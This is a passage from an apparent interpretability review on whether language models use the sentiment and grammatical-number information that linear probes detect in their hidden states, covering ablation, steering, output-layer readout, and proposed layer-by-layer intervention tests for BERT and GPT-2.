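A random direction usually accounts for only a tiny share of a state's length, so these controls don't show the effect of a disturbance as large as removing the probe's direction. Radwan also sets the projection to zero instead of to its average. The 50.5% for Qwen3 8B could mean that the model lost all usable sentiment information, or that it could no longer answer any question properly. Testing the altered model on an unrelated task would help distinguish the two.

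Radwan reports that adding the sentiment direction steers text generation in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen or Gemma. Khan and colleagues found that small additions did change whether Qwen2.5 favored "positive" or "negative" as an answer. Adding a vector along the sentiment direction, with 5% of the state's length, shifted the 3B model's log-odds on SST-2 by 2.3, while none of 50 random directions shifted them by more than 0.5. Choosing between two labels is an easier test than generating text, so the results need not conflict.

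### When the output layer cannot express the information

A model can also hold a label in its last hidden state and still answer at chance. Its choice between two words depends only on the dot product of that state with the difference between the words' output vectors, as in the earlier formula for next-token odds. Suppose positive reviews produce the state $(3,\,1)$ and negative ones $(-3,\,1)$, but the difference vector is $(0,\,1)$. Both kinds of review then score 1, and the model answers "positive" every time. A probe can use the direction $(1,\,0)$ and classify every review correctly. If training changes the difference vector to $(1,\,0.2)$, the scores become 3.2 and −2.8, and the model answers correctly without any change in the hidden states.

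In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B choose "are" over "is" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". By step 512, a probe on the last hidden state could identify the subject's number almost perfectly, but the model's choices were still at chance. Output layers from other intermediate checkpoints did no better on the same states.

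They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the output layer learned. The gap closed sooner when that layer learned faster, while the final loss hardly changed.

This work examines grammar over the course of training rather than sentiment across layers, and He and colleagues find the largest gaps early in training. But the same geometry applies to the intermediate layers of a trained model. In a 32-layer model, the state after layer 14 does not go directly to the output layer, so its sentiment direction need not align with the output layer's vectors for "positive" and "negative". Later layers can still move the sentiment information to the last position and align it with those vectors. The logit lens, which applies the output layer to an intermediate state, may therefore show no sentiment at a layer where a probe succeeds and where an ablation would change the final answer.

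### Few equivalent tests in encoders

All the sentiment interventions described so far used decoders. Equivalent tests in encoder-only models seem rare, so there is much less evidence about whether BERT or RoBERTa uses the sentiment a probe reads.

The closest example is *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025), which intervened on feed-forward neurons in layer 10 of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on emotion categories. For one comment about a horror podcast, changing neuron 700 alone altered the predicted label, but changing it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not, because their effects cancelled. Neurons in that layer can therefore affect the prediction, but the experiment did not compare layers, and fine-tuning had already trained the model to produce emotion labels.

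The work on relative clauses shows that layer-by-layer interventions are feasible in a pretrained encoder. For sentiment, a researcher could follow each review with "It was" and a masked word, and compare BERT's scores for "great" and "terrible". GPT-2 could continue the same text after "It was". Swapping the activations' components along the sentiment direction between equally long positive and negative reviews, one layer at a time, would show how much each layer's swap changes the model's predictions. These effects could be compared with the probe's results at each layer. The researcher should swap the components at all the review's positions in one run and at single positions in others, because a change at one word spreads differently under the two models' attention masks.
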